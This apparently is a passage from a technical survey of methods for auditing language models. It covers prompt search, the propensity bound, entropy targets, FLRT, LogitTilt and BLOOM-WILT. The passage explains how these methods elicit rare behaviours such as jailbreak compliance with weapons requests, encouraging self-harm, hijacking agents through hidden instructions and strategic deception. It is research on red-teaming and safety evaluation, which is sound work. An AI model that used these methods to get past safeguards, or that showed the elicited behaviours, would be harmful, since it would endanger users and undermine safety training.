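Training has three stages. It is easy to get a response from a prompt and hard to go the other way, so Li and colleagues first ran the audited model on a million pieces of web text, swapped each pair round, and trained the investigator to predict the text from its continuation. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse outputs. Here the better prompt of a pair was the one that made y more likely. DPO alone tended to settle on a single trick, telling the model to repeat the string. The last stage therefore reruns DPO several times with a modified reward,

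log p_m(y | x) − λ · log p_θ(x | y),

where p_θ now stands for the mixture of investigators from earlier rounds. A trick that earlier rounds overused has a high p_θ and loses reward, so the next round has to find another. This procedure is a form of Frank–Wolfe optimisation, which builds a solution by averaging the answers to a series of simpler problems.

On 4,096 held-out continuations, DPO raised the average elicitation score from −1.229 to −0.922 but cut the entropy from 0.897 to 0.400. The mixture of all rounds had a lower average than DPO, −1.150, but a higher entropy, 1.432. When Li and colleagues took the best of several prompts for each string, the mixture scored higher than DPO, −0.528 against −0.621, so variety helps an auditor who can make more than one attempt.

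Rubric elicitation replaces the target string with a question about the response and the desired answer. A verifier model reads the response, and the reward is the log-probability it assigns to that answer. Li and colleagues did not optimise prompts for this reward directly, because that approach did much worse in early trials. They trained one model to write responses that satisfy the rubric and another to find prompts for those responses. The verifier's reward therefore determines the string, and the prompt search uses that string as a token target, so the method inherits some of the weaknesses of string targets. A response that scores well with the verifier may be one that the audited model would hardly ever write.

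They tried this on 3,600 common misconceptions, which the model was meant to endorse, and 3,804 descriptions of disordered behaviour from a psychiatric manual. With 25 attempts per behaviour, the full method succeeded on 85.2% of the misconceptions and 80.7% of the descriptions. The investigator had already reached 81.7% and 75.5% after the first stage, before any optimisation against a score, so most of the success came from learning to predict prompts from the model's responses. Llama-3.1 8B also served as the verifier, and these figures don't measure how often it was wrong.

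Optimisation mattered far more for 50 harmful requests that the model refuses, where success rose from 42% after the first stage to 98% after DPO. The target was the standard agreeable opening. Li and colleagues had to add a judge to the reward because the investigator could otherwise be rewarded for replies that agreed but were then harmless. Later rounds each succeeded on 80% to 88% of the requests. Their mixture matched DPO's 98%, with an entropy of 2.08 compared with DPO's 0.30.

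### When every score is zero

All of this assumes that some samples score better than others. Suppose a behaviour appears once in 10,000 responses, and the auditor draws a batch of 100. The chance that the batch contains even one example is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^100 ≈ 1%.

In 99 batches out of 100, every score is zero and the search gets no signal. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin et al., 2026) gives the general formula for a yes/no reward. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, a group of K attempts carries a signal with probability 1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K, because there is no signal when all the attempts fail or all succeed. A group of eight almost always carries a signal when s is 1/2, but when s is one in a million, even a group of 100 carries one only once in 10,000 tries.

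Even with enough samples to see occasional successes, the auditor still has to detect whether a new prompt is better than the old one. If a new prompt doubles the success rate from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, the auditor expects about 10 successes from the old prompt and 20 from the new one in 100,000 samples of each. That difference is still less than two standard deviations.

Yin and colleagues encountered an extreme case when training a small model to hijack software agents through instructions hidden in text the agents read. Against two recent OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra, the untrained attacker never succeeded, and two existing reinforcement-learning methods still had a 0% success rate after training. The researchers call this the cold-start problem, in which training has no successes to reinforce.

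Even a graded judge does not help with a model that gives the same flat refusal every time.

### The propensity bound

In June 2025 Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, introduced a target that can improve before the audited model has shown the behaviour. Schwettmann (2025), in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, describes the idea as sampling from a separate proposal model to get a smoother reward. The search scores responses from the proposal model q, which shows the behaviour readily, and then calculates how likely the audited model p is to write them.

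One can derive the bound in two lines. Let S be 0 for a response that fully shows the behaviour and negative for anything less, down to −100. For a positive weight λ, exp(λS) is 1 for full successes and close to 0 for clear failures, so its average over the audited model's responses is a soft version of the success probability. Rewriting that average over samples from q, the reweighting step known as importance sampling, and using the fact that the log of an average is never less than the average of the logs, gives

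log E_{y∼p}[exp(λS)] = log E_{y∼q}[(p(y | x) / q(y | x)) · exp(λS)]
≥ E_{y∼q}[λS + log p(y | x) − log q(y | x)].

The last line is the propensity bound (PRBO). *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) gives the reward for a single sampled response as λS + log p − log q. Computing it requires the audited model's probabilities for a given text, but no gradients through that model.

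The German example shows why this is smoother. Suppose q always answers in German, choosing evenly among 100 replies, and the audited model gives each of those replies a probability of one in a million. The audited model then answers in German once in 10,000 times. A sample from q scores log(10⁻⁶ / 10⁻²) = −9.2, which is the log of that rate. If a new prompt doubles the rate, the score rises by 0.69. One sample from q shows this increase, which 100,000 direct samples from the audited model could barely detect.

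The example is a favourable case, because q writes German replies in the same proportions as the audited model would. Suppose instead that the audited model puts its one-in-10,000 probability of replying in German on only half of those replies and gives each of the others a probability of one in a trillion. The bound falls to −15.8, which guarantees a rate of only about one in seven million. The gap between the bound and the log of the true rate is the KL divergence between q and the audited model's own distribution of successful responses. With a poor proposal, the bound can therefore be very low even when the behaviour is fairly common. The bound may also rise because the two models' wording has become more similar, without the behaviour becoming more likely.

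A later version from Transluce also draws one natural response from the audited model and keeps the better result:

max{λS(y_q) + log p(y_q | x) − log q(y_q | x), λS(y_p)} − log 2,

where y_q comes from the proposal and y_p from the audited model. For the natural response the two probabilities cancel. The average of two valid estimates is at least half of the larger one, which is why subtracting log 2 keeps the result a lower bound. The proposal guides the search while successes are rare, and the natural samples take over once they become common.

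Transluce used the bound to train prompt-writing models against Llama 3.1, Llama 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, according to the lab's profile in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*. The prompts had to be realistic, and some ordinary-looking messages led models to encourage self-harm. Schwettmann recounts a case in which a Qwen model told a simulated user with anxiety and depression to cut their own skin as a reminder of being alive.

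Burzyński and colleagues later tested the bound on behaviours chosen for their difficulty, namely giving instructions for making chemical weapons, explosives and drugs. None had succeeded in about 5,100 attempts on the original model. They trained a separate prompt-writing model for each of twelve combinations of behaviour and audited model, using as the proposal a copy of the audited model fine-tuned to stop refusing. Training on the propensity bound produced full successes in one of the twelve combinations, as did training directly on the judge's score. Training against a series of gradually less weakened copies produced successes in all twelve, which shows that the behaviours could be elicited.

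The results were different when one prompt-writing model learned eight behaviours together. On 39 behaviours outside the training set, the bound gave an average success rate of 60.0% against Gemma 4 31B, compared with 7.0% for direct training. Against gpt-oss-120b, the bound gave 62.8% and direct training 56.4%. The researchers had not selected behaviours for difficulty in this experiment, and the easier ones may have taught the prompt-writing model enough to manage the harder ones.

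The bound failed on single behaviours partly because the prompt-writing model kept refusing to write prompts in many runs. When Burzyński and colleagues trained this refusal away for one explosive, still only one run out of three produced any successes. Quadrupling the number of samples per step, with the refusal left in place, produced no successes. The result also depended heavily on λ. In trial runs on one nerve agent, the later version of the bound reached 19.9% at λ = 1.1, 0% at 0.9 and 0.8% at 1.3, while the original version failed at every value.

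The formula may explain the failure at low values of λ. An irrelevant prompt, to which both models give the same harmless answer, scores about −100λ. A prompt that brings out the behaviour in the proposal scores log p − log q, which might be −105 for a long response. The irrelevant prompt therefore scores higher at λ = 0.9 (−90 against −105) but lower at λ = 1.1 (−110 against −105). The drop at 1.3 is harder to explain and, with one run per setting, may be due to chance.

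### More samples or a better prompt

An auditor with a fixed amount of computing power can use it to improve the prompt or to draw more responses to the prompts already found. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*. They ran five search methods on four open models with 100 harmful requests. They saved every intermediate prompt and sampled many responses to each, so they could work out afterwards what any division of the computing power would have achieved.

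Sampling a response takes little computation compared with searching for a prompt. One step of GCG uses as much computation as sampling 92 responses of 256 tokens, and one step of the REINFORCE version uses as much as sampling 392. One round of PAIR, a method in which another model rewrites the prompt, uses as much as sampling 35. Yet the standard protocol for GCG samples only one response, at the end, which takes less than 0.01% of its computation.

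Stopping the optimisation early and drawing 100 to 200 responses reached the same level of harm as the standard protocols with the least computation. In the best cases this cut computation by a factor of about 100, and at equal computation sampling raised success by up to 37 percentage points. For higher levels of harm, the best plan was to draw about 500 responses, the most that Beyer and colleagues tried. Whether the samples came all at the end, evenly through the search, or in a block over the last steps made little difference.

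Sampling more responses also changed which model looked safer. After 250 steps of ordinary GCG, the success rate with one response per request was 20% on Gemma 3 1B and 37% on Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 responses per request, the rates were 87% and 79%. Gemma refused more often but was more prone to rare, severe lapses, which seldom appear in a single response.

Among the saved prompts, only those from GCG, and to a smaller extent PAIR, were consistently better than the ones the attacks had started with. Even GCG mostly turned refusals into non-refusals, and the share of non-refusals that were seriously harmful hardly changed. This is expected with the fixed string, which rewards only agreement. But the REINFORCE version showed much the same pattern, although its judge rates harm directly, and Beyer and colleagues could not say why. This weakens the explanation that judge-based scoring works better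 because it steers the model past empty compliance, though it does not undo the gains in success that Geisler and colleagues measured.

The average score is the wrong thing to maximise if the auditor will draw many responses and keep the worst. Suppose every response to prompt A scores 0.3, while one response in 20 to prompt B scores 0.9 and the rest score 0. A has the higher average, 0.3 against 0.045, but 50 responses to B have a 92% chance of including at least one that scores 0.9.

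Beyer and colleagues designed a target for this situation. It ignores both string and judge during the search and makes the first token of the reply as unpredictable as possible, by maximising the entropy

H = −Σ_t p(t | x) · log p(t | x),

where t runs over a set of allowed first tokens, with p rescaled to sum to 1 over that set. Special tokens, such as the one that ends the text, are not in the set. A safety-trained model usually puts most of its probability on a few ways to begin a refusal. Spreading the probability out gives other openings a chance, and the judge then picks through the samples.

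With 50 responses per request, success rates after 5 and 250 steps of GCG were as follows.

| Audited model | String, 5 steps | Entropy, 5 steps | String, 250 steps | Entropy, 250 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 44% | 56% | 87% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 64% | 79% | 84% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 7% | 3% | 11% | 7% |
| Llama 2 7B trained to recover from bad openings | 4% | 5% | 52% | 55% |

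With only one response per request, the entropy target was worse after 250 steps on all four models. Sampling alone did not match the entropy search. On Llama 3.1, 1,000 responses to the unmodified request gave 65%, while 50 responses after the search gave 84%.

The entropy target contains no description of the behaviour the auditor wants. It works for harmful requests because the request already specifies that behaviour, and the main alternative to refusing is answering. If nobody has asked for the behaviour, such as answering an English question in German, making the first token less predictable would mostly produce more ways of beginning in English.

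### Errors in the judge and loss of variety

A search maximises the judge's score, including its mistakes, and when the behaviour is rare, even a small error rate can mislead the search. Suppose that one response in 10,000 shows the behaviour and the judge wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among 10,000 responses, it will flag about 100 that don't show the behaviour and one that does. Nearly all the reward then comes from mistakes, so the search moves towards responses that the judge wrongly flags. Drawing many samples has the same weakness, since this judge has a 63% chance of wrongly flagging at least one of 100 harmless responses. Beyer and colleagues chose a judge designed to raise few false alarms, which is important for their method.

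Burzyński and colleagues had five other models re-mark a sample of the responses to check how far their results depended on the judge. Pairs of judges agreed on pass or fail in 78% to 90% of cases, while two runs of the original judge agreed in 93%. Some judges accepted technical answers that others rejected as wrong. When gpt-oss-120b judged its own responses, it tended to give them higher marks than the other judges did. Judges can agree on a wrong verdict, and Burzyński and colleagues say that confidence in the verdicts would probably require human experts.

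One safeguard is to score the final results with a measure that was not used during the search. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) did this in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write attacks, with rewards from a judge that followed machine-written rubrics. They then tested it on kinds of misbehaviour absent from training, using the detectors of garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models. The trained model still did better than the untrained one, so it had learned more than how to score well with one judge. Because the detectors were not used in training, the test was also a fair approximation of an auditor meeting a new behaviour.

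A perfect judge would not cure the loss of variety, since repeating the best single prompt is enough to maximise an average score. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) names the usual remedy, a penalty on the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point π₀. With a penalty of weight β, the ideal distribution of prompts becomes

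π(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp(J(x)/β).

If two prompts start out equally likely and score 0.9 and 0.8, then with β = 0.1 the higher-scoring prompt ends up about 2.7 times as likely as the other, which remains possible.

A loss of variety may not show up in the score. In Burzyński and colleagues' curriculum runs, penalty weights from 0 to 1 gave similar final scores, but with no penalty the prompt-writing model collapsed to nearly a single output in two out of three runs. At a weight of 2, two out of three runs failed before they reached the original model.

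Another way to avoid finding many near-identical prompts is to search for categories of prompts rather than individual ones. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi et al., 2026) searches for categories of user query, described in plain language, that lead a model to violate a written specification of its character. The method scores each category, which has to cause violations across different queries, so one odd wording is not enough.

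## Scoring the difference between two output distributions

An auditor can compare the audited model with a reference that already shows the behaviour. The reference might be a copy of the model with extra training, or the same model instructed to show the behaviour. At every position in a text, both models assign a probability to each token in the vocabulary, and the optimisation target is the difference between these two distributions. This gives a more detailed signal than a judge, which gives a whole response a single number, or a string target, which covers only one wording.

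### Why a reference gives a denser signal

Let q(v) be the reference's probability for token v as the next token, and p(v) the audited model's. A common measure of the gap is the cross-entropy

XE(q, p) = −Σ_v q(v) · log p(v).

This loss equals the KL divergence of p from q plus the entropy of q. The search cannot change the entropy of q, so the loss is lowest when p matches q. If q puts all its probability on one token, the loss reduces to the string loss. Its derivative with respect to the audited model's logit for token v is p(v) − q(v), so reducing the loss means raising the logit of every token to which the reference gives more probability than the audited model does.

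Suppose the reference opens its reply about Vienna with "Die" 50% of the time, "Wien" 40% and "The" 10%. With one candidate prompt, the audited model opens with "Die" 10% of the time, "Wien" 80% and "The" 10%. With another, it opens with "Die" 10% of the time, "Wien" 10% and "The" 80%. A string target built on "Die" gives both prompts a loss of 2.3. The cross-entropy is 1.5 for the prompt that mostly produces German and 2.1 for the one that mostly produces English.

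Distillation means training one model to imitate another's probabilities, and the extra detail in those probabilities can improve accuracy. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), a speech recogniser trained on 3% of the usual data reached 44.5% accuracy on test data with ordinary labels and 57.0% with the probabilities of a fully trained model. Training on all the data with ordinary labels gave 58.9%.

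Comparing output distributions gives feedback at every token, which is an advantage over using a judge. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares reinforcement learning to playing chess and hearing only who won, and distillation to having each move graded. It cites results from the team behind the Qwen3 models, in which distillation raised a model's score on a mathematics test to 74.4% using 1,800 GPU hours, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% using 17,920.

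These experiments changed a model's weights, whereas a prompt search can change only the input and may never get p close to q. A prompt search can also lower its loss by making the audited model copy features of the reference's outputs that are unrelated to the behaviour, such as layout or tone. Similarly, Thinking Machines warn that a model trained on another model's outputs can pick up that model's style and confidence without its accuracy.

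### FLRT

Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *FLRT*, used a reference to search for prompts. Both had worked on the competition entry that introduced the mellowmax loss, and they had again run into models that agreed to a request and then refused. When the target was a string, their search often found prompts that contained part of it. The audited model repeated that part, which brought the loss close to zero, and then declined to continue. Llama-3 was also far more likely to begin with "Here" than with "Sure", by a factor of about 500 million for one harmful request.

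Their method first undoes the safety training in a copy of the audited model by fine-tuning the copy on 2,500 examples of harmful output. The fine-tuning uses LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The copy then writes the start of an answer to the plain request. The audited model receives this partial answer after a longer prompt, which consists of the request and text the search has added around it. At each token of the answer, the program compares the two models' predictions for what comes next.

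If t₁, …, t_K are the tokens of the copy's answer, and qᵢ and pᵢ are the two models' distributions for token i, the loss is

−(1/F) Σ_{i≤F} log pᵢ(tᵢ) + (1/(K − F)) Σ_{i>F} XE(qᵢ, pᵢ) + penalties on the prompt.

The first F tokens (six in the main experiments) therefore still have an ordinary string loss, and the contrast with the copy starts after them. Thompson and Sklar say the loss is equivalent to a KL divergence, which is true only with the two distributions in the order given here, but they print them in the opposite order. They also stop counting improvements once a token's loss falls below −log 0.6 (about 0.51). Raising a token's probability from 0.6 to 0.99 then gains nothing, so the search focuses on tokens that are still unlikely. Mellowmax serves the same purpose.

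They prefer this loss for three reasons: it rewards the search less for forcing exact words; the text comes from a close relative of the audited model, so the audited model could plausibly write it; and full distributions carry more information per example.

A second version replaces the output comparison with the squared distance between the two models' activations at layer 20, which makes it an internal target rather than a contrast target. For this version, *FLRT* fine-tunes the copy only up to layer 4. The later layers are then the same in both models, so similar activations at layer 20 should lead to similar outputs. All the success rates in *FLRT* come from the output version, and the activation version appears only in sample prompts, so the results do not show which works better.

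On 520 harmful requests, the output version succeeded on 96.0% with Llama-2-7B, 93.5% with Llama-3-8B, 95.4% with Phi-3-mini and 99.4% with Vicuna-7B. For Llama-2, Thompson and Sklar list published rates of 56.0% for GCG and 67.1% for the best earlier method that produced fluent prompts. However, other papers judged success differently, and Thompson and Sklar also strengthened the search by letting it insert and delete tokens and use longer prompts. They did not run the improved search with the old string loss, so the gain could owe as much to the search as to the target.

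Perplexity also makes the prompts look more natural than they are. Perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy per token, was 32.9 for the Llama-2 prompts and over 100,000 for GCG's, but the search reached the lower figure partly by repeating tokens. Thompson and Sklar designed a repetition penalty and an average over several models' perplexities to prevent this, but used neither in the runs that produced these success rates.

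In another experiment, they used both safeguards and optimised one prompt on ten requests and three models together. It succeeded on 88% to 90% of new requests to those models, but on only 3% of those to Llama-3-8B. The prompt ended in formatting instructions, which they suspected came from the fine-tuned copies' formatting preferences, in which case the search was partly imitating style.

### LogitTilt

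An auditor can also get a reference by instructing the audited model to show the behaviour, which requires no training. LogitTilt, the output-side half of Skapars and Manino's BLOOM-WILT, does this and mixes the reference directly into the sampling, so the auditor doesn't have to search for a prompt that makes the model imitate the reference. The reference can also come from an earlier checkpoint of the model, or from a version with altered activations, as in Angell and colleagues' work on estimating rates.

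At each token the program runs the same weights twice. One run sees only the conversation x and the reply so far. The other also sees a system prompt s that calls for the behaviour and a short opening phrase π that makes a refusal less likely. An auditing model writes both from a description of the behaviour, and neither appears in the finished transcript. The program adds the log-probabilities,

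z_t = log p(· | x, y_<t) + β · log p(· | s, x, π, y_<t),

and samples the next token from softmax(z_t). Writing q for the prompted distribution, each token's chance is proportional to p · q^β. The strength β controls how much the prompted run counts, and β = 0 gives ordinary sampling.

The formula is the answer to an optimisation problem. Among all distributions r for the next token, it is the one that maximises

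E_{v∼r}[β · log q(v)] − KL(r ‖ p),

which rewards tokens that the prompted model finds likely and penalises distance from the unprompted model. It has the same form as the penalised objective for prompt-writing models in the previous section, with log q(v) as the reward.

Before sampling, LogitTilt also removes every token whose probability under the unprompted model is below 10⁻⁴. If no token remains, it uses the unprompted model's most likely token.

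An example with a three-token vocabulary shows what the strength and the floor do. Suppose the model is about to answer the question about Vienna, and the reference has an instruction to write in German. The reference usually opens with "Natürlich" ("of course"), as if acknowledging the instruction, but the unprompted model would almost never open that way.

| Token | Unprompted | Prompted | β = 1, no floor | β = 3, no floor | β = 3, with floor |
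|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 98.995% | 1% | 91.3% | 2.2% | 12.0% |
| Die | 1% | 9% | 8.3% | 16.3% | 88.0% |
| Natürlich | 0.005% | 90% | 0.4% | 81.5% | 0% |

For "Die" at β = 3, the product is 0.01 × 0.09³ = 7.3 × 10⁻⁶. For "Natürlich" it is 0.00005 × 0.9³ = 3.6 × 10⁻⁵, which is five times as large. Without the floor, the reply would therefore usually open with a word that has a one in 20,000 chance under the unprompted model. The floor removes that word, and most of its probability passes to "Die", which the unprompted model sometimes uses.

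Many related methods add the difference between two sets of log-probabilities instead. If both come from the audited model, this gives log p + β(log q − log p). At β = 1 the formula reduces to log q, and the example would yield "Natürlich" 90% of the time. When β is above 1, the formula favours tokens to which the unprompted model assigns low probability. LogitTilt favours tokens that are likely in both runs, which suits an auditor who wants plausible examples.

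Adding log-probabilities also sharpens the distribution where the two runs agree, because the result is proportional to p^(1+β). With β = 1.5, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become 84%, 15% and 1%. The output then contains more high-probability tokens whether or not it shows the behaviour, which inflates any measure of plausibility based on token probabilities.

### The BLOOM-WILT experiment

Skapars and Manino built their comparison on an existing Anthropic tool, described in *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). An auditing model analyses a description of the behaviour, invents scenarios in which the behaviour might appear, plays the user in each one, and rates each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the audited model showed the behaviour. Skapars and Manino changed only the conversation stage. They used 100 scenarios per behaviour, with three exchanges in each and replies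 of up to 250 tokens. The auditing model was Gemma-4-26B-A4B.

Presence is again the judge's average rating as a percentage, and output probability is the unaltered model's average probability per token of the reply. Skapars and Manino matched the methods by running time. Eight rounds of ordinary sampling took about 50 minutes on two GPUs, which was enough time for seven rounds of G-PAIR (their version of rewriting by another model), five of LogitTilt, or one of BEAST-in (the beam search over the user's message).

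The table gives the results for self-harm encouragement from Qwen3.5-4B. BEAST-out applies the beam search to the audited model's reply, TokenBias adds the same bonus for related words at every step, and WILT combines G-PAIR with LogitTilt. The probabilities are geometric means. The second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, re-rated the same transcripts.

| Method | Side | What it favours | Presence | Presence, second judge | Output probability |
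|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of N | Neither | Highly rated samples | 51.0% | 44.3% | 27.5% |
| BEAST-in | Input | Probability of a reply with the behaviour | 31.7% | 33.4% | 28.0% |
| FLRT (adapted) | Input | Similarity to the prompted model | 33.5% | 33.4% | 25.8% |
| G-PAIR | Input | The judge's rating | 66.2% | 55.4% | 27.6% |
| BEAST-out | Output | A judge's "yes" on the partial reply | 51.3% | 45.5% | 21.6% |
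| TokenBias | Output | Words related to the behaviour | 64.7% | 44.9% | 24.8% |
| LogitTilt | Output | Tokens likely with and without the instruction | 99.5% | 96.0% | 37.1% |
| WILT | Both | As for G-PAIR and LogitTilt | 100.0% | 94.1% | 40.0% |

Presence was already 99.0% when Skapars and Manino sampled without the floor from the model prompted to encourage self-harm, so the high presence with LogitTilt is unsurprising. LogitTilt also raised output probability from 13.4% to 37.1% while keeping the behaviour. This is more informative because it means the replies were at least as predictable to the unprompted model, token by token, as its own ordinary ones.

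Part of that rise came from sharpening, which Skapars and Manino tested by raising the sampling temperature to cancel it. Presence fell only to 97.6%, and the geometric mean fell to 31.7%, still above the 27.8% for ordinary sampling in the same test. Removing the floor left presence at 99.6%, and removing the opening phrase lowered it only to 98.1%, so neither mattered much for this behaviour and model. Early trials suggested that the opening phrase matters more elsewhere.

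The source of the second distribution mattered more. When a smaller Qwen model supplied the prompted distribution, presence was 68.1%. Weak-to-strong, an existing method that adds the difference between the same small model's prompted and unprompted log-probabilities, gave 22.0%, slightly less than the 23.5% from a single ordinary conversation. Skapars and Manino point out that this difference tends to fade as a reply gets longer, so the method mainly affects the opening. They tuned β separately for each method, so subtracting the unprompted log-probabilities may not explain the whole drop from 68.1%.

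Across four small open models and eight behaviours, WILT had higher presence than best-of-N sampling in 30 of 32 settings, including all 24 on Llama-3.2-3B, Phi-4-mini and Qwen3.5-4B. The two exceptions were on Gemma-4-E4B, where presence was 32.2% with WILT and 34.6% with best-of-N for self-harm encouragement, and 70.4% and 72.6% for strategic deception. Some of WILT's gains on Gemma were only a point or two, and LogitTilt alone did worse than ordinary sampling on five of the eight behaviours. Gemma sometimes refused even when instructed to encourage self-harm, which may have left LogitTilt with a poor reference.

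The method can also change which model looks safer. Dangerous medical advice had a presence of 29.9% in Qwen and 70.1% in Llama with ordinary sampling, but 92.6% and 81.5% with WILT. The behaviours included a harmless control, bringing up goblins in an unrelated conversation, as ChatGPT once did. On this control, Llama scored 11.4% with ordinary sampling, close to the minimum possible score of about 10%, and 86.2% with WILT. Gemma scored only 12.3% with WILT.

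The replies were mostly specific to the intended behaviour. Skapars and Manino re-rated each set of WILT's transcripts with the rubrics for the other seven behaviours, and every set scored highest on the rubric for its intended behaviour. However, the rubric for reinforcing delusions was too broad. The self-harm transcripts scored 76.0% on it, not far below their 82.8% on the self-harm rubric.

### Input-side and output-side search

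Skapars and Manino conclude that steering the output is more promising than searching over the input. The table supports this for LogitTilt but not for output-side methods in general. G-PAIR, which works on the input, had higher presence than BEAST-out and TokenBias, and led both by about ten points with the second judge.

Moving the beam search from the input to the output raised presence by 19.6 points, but it also changed the objective from the probability of one reply to a judge's assessment of what the model was writing. The previous sections give reasons to expect a judge to do better whether the search is over inputs or outputs. Skapars and Manino acknowledge that the two objectives differ and that this comparison alone doesn't settle whether moving the search caused the gain.

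The methods also had unequal chances to discard bad results. For methods with several rounds, Skapars and Manino kept one transcript per scenario after each run, choosing for high presence as long as average output probability stayed at or above that of best-of-N sampling. BEAST-in, BEAST-out and FLRT produced only one transcript per scenario. Choosing among eight rounds raised presence for ordinary sampling from 23.5% to 51.0%. BEAST-in and FLRT raised presence by 8 and 10 points over a single ordinary conversation, but using the same time for extra samples would have raised it more.

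This fits the earlier finding by Beyer and colleagues that sampling takes little computation compared with changing the prompt. One step of the original BEAST method used as much computation as sampling 45 responses. But selection does not explain LogitTilt's lead, because one LogitTilt reply in a single exchange had about the same presence as the best of eight ordinary three-exchange conversations.

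The FLRT result is weak evidence about the original method. Skapars and Manino dropped its gradients and fluency penalties, and replaced the fine-tuned copy with the prompted model. They ran six iterations of eight candidates, with two restarts, whereas Thompson and Sklar had used 1,400 iterations of 16. Random swaps did well in Geisler and colleagues' ablation, but with 512 candidates per step. The task also differed, as the original method aimed to get an explicit harmful request answered, while the auditors wanted the model to raise self-harm itself.

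The adapted version is still a useful comparison in one respect, because it used the same kind of prompted reference as LogitTilt. FLRT had to find a message that made the audited model imitate the reference, while LogitTilt let the reference influence every token directly. Presence was 33.5% for FLRT and 99.5% for LogitTilt, which shows how much easier direct influence is within this budget. But the two results are different kinds of evidence. A successful FLRT prompt makes the unaltered model produce the behaviour, and anyone can confirm this by running it. A LogitTilt reply comes from an altered sampler, so whether it represents the audited model depends on the output probabilities.

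LogitTilt's lead largely held when Skapars and Manino repeated the comparison for political bias, self-harm encouragement and strategic deception on Qwen and Gemma. On Qwen, output steering led by 14 to 49 points at matched output probability. On Gemma, it led by 12 to 36 points, but mostly by producing outputs with probabilities up to three points below those of ordinary sampling.

All four audited models have only about 3 to 5 billion parameters. Larger models may be more likely to detect that an invented scenario is a test, and may then behave differently. LogitTilt also requires the model's probabilities for every token, so it can't be used with services that return only text.

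### Presence is not a rate

A presence of 100% means that the judge gave the highest score to the chosen transcript in every scenario. The model could still encourage self-harm in fewer than one in a thousand such conversations. An average rating also doesn't show how the ratings are spread. Presence is 55% if half the transcripts score 10 and half score 1, but also if half score 5 and half score 6. For this reason, Gupta and colleagues separately report the share of transcripts that score at least 7, which they call the elicitation rate. This rate also depends on the scenarios that the auditing model invented.

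Output probability does not fill the gap, because averaging over tokens can hide a few decisive choices. Suppose the tokens in a 250-token reply have a geometric mean probability of 37.1%, and three of them become 100 times less likely. The probability of the whole reply falls by a factor of a million, but the geometric mean falls only to 35.1%. If the reply turns from comfort to encouragement at those three tokens, the behaviour may be very rare even though the average token probability looks ordinary. The floor of 10⁻⁴ applies to each token separately, so it would allow all three if each had a probability of one in a thousand.

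Skapars and Mino therefore measured directly how many ordinary samples it takes to match one LogitTilt sample. For six combinations of model and behaviour, they gave both methods the same user message and let the model reply once. They drew ordinary replies until the average score of the best ones equalled LogitTilt's. This took between 11 and 898 replies, with a median of 48.5. LogitTilt completed only five rounds in the time ordinary sampling completed eight, so it reduced computing time by a factor of roughly 7 to 560.

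Matching LogitTilt took the most samples for self-harm encouragement on Qwen, which the presence scores did not predict. Ordinary replies scored 44 points below LogitTilt's for self-harm encouragement and 48 points below for political bias, but matching LogitTilt took 898 samples for self-harm encouragement and only 63 for political bias. Ordinary replies also scored nearly the same for political bias on Gemma (27%) as on Qwen (28%), but matching LogitTilt on Gemma took 491 samples. The true numbers may be higher, because choosing the best of several hundred ratings favours replies that the judge mistakenly rated too high.

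The experiment shows that unaltered models can produce replies that the judge scores as highly as LogitTilt's. But these replies differed from LogitTilt's, and LogitTilt assigned them no higher probability than earlier ordinary replies. The method therefore makes some, but not all, examples of the behaviour much more common. Its examples were about as varied across scenarios as ordinary samples.

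LogitTilt is best suited to behaviours like model B's, which have a small probability on ordinary prompts, when the auditor wants examples without drawing thousands of samples. Model A answers in German only after a certain phrase, and LogitTilt could make it write German without that phrase. The low output probabilities might show that something was wrong with those replies, but the auditor couldn't identify the phrase from them.

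## Scoring activations inside the model

To find a prompt that makes the unaltered model answer in German, an auditor has to search over inputs, and the reply may stay in English until the search has almost succeeded. With an internal target, the auditor scores each prompt by the activations it produces, which may change earlier. The auditor picks something inside the model that represents the behaviour, such as the German direction, and searches for text that activates it more strongly.

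### Choosing what to read

The smallest target is a single neuron in an MLP, whose activation is one number. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) studies a neuron in the open model Pythia-12B that responds to "for example", "i.e." and similar phrases. The pattern was clear only for activations above 5, and many unrelated prompts produced lower values. SAE latents are usually more specific, but someone has to train the autoencoder and then find a latent that matches the behaviour.

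With labelled examples, the auditor can define the behaviour directly. Suppose activations had two coordinates instead of several thousand. Two German texts have activations (2, 3) and (6, 3), and two English texts have (0, 2) and (4, 2). The German mean is (4, 3) and the English mean is (2, 2), so the difference-of-means direction is v = (2, 1). Dividing v by its length, √5, gives the unit direction u = (0.89, 0.45).

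The score of a text with activation h is v·h. The German texts score 7 and 15, and the English texts score 2 and 10. The English text that scores 10 outranks the German text that scores 7 because the first coordinate varies a lot for reasons unrelated to language. A probe can avoid this error by relying on the second coordinate, which is 3 for both German texts and 2 for both English ones.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, connect the two approaches with a formula:

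w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ v,

where Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class. In the example, the variance within each class is 4 along the first coordinate and 0 along the second, so w_λ is proportional to (2/(4 + λ), 1/λ). With λ = 1 this is (0.4, 1), which ranks all four texts correctly. As λ grows, the direction turns back towards (2, 1).

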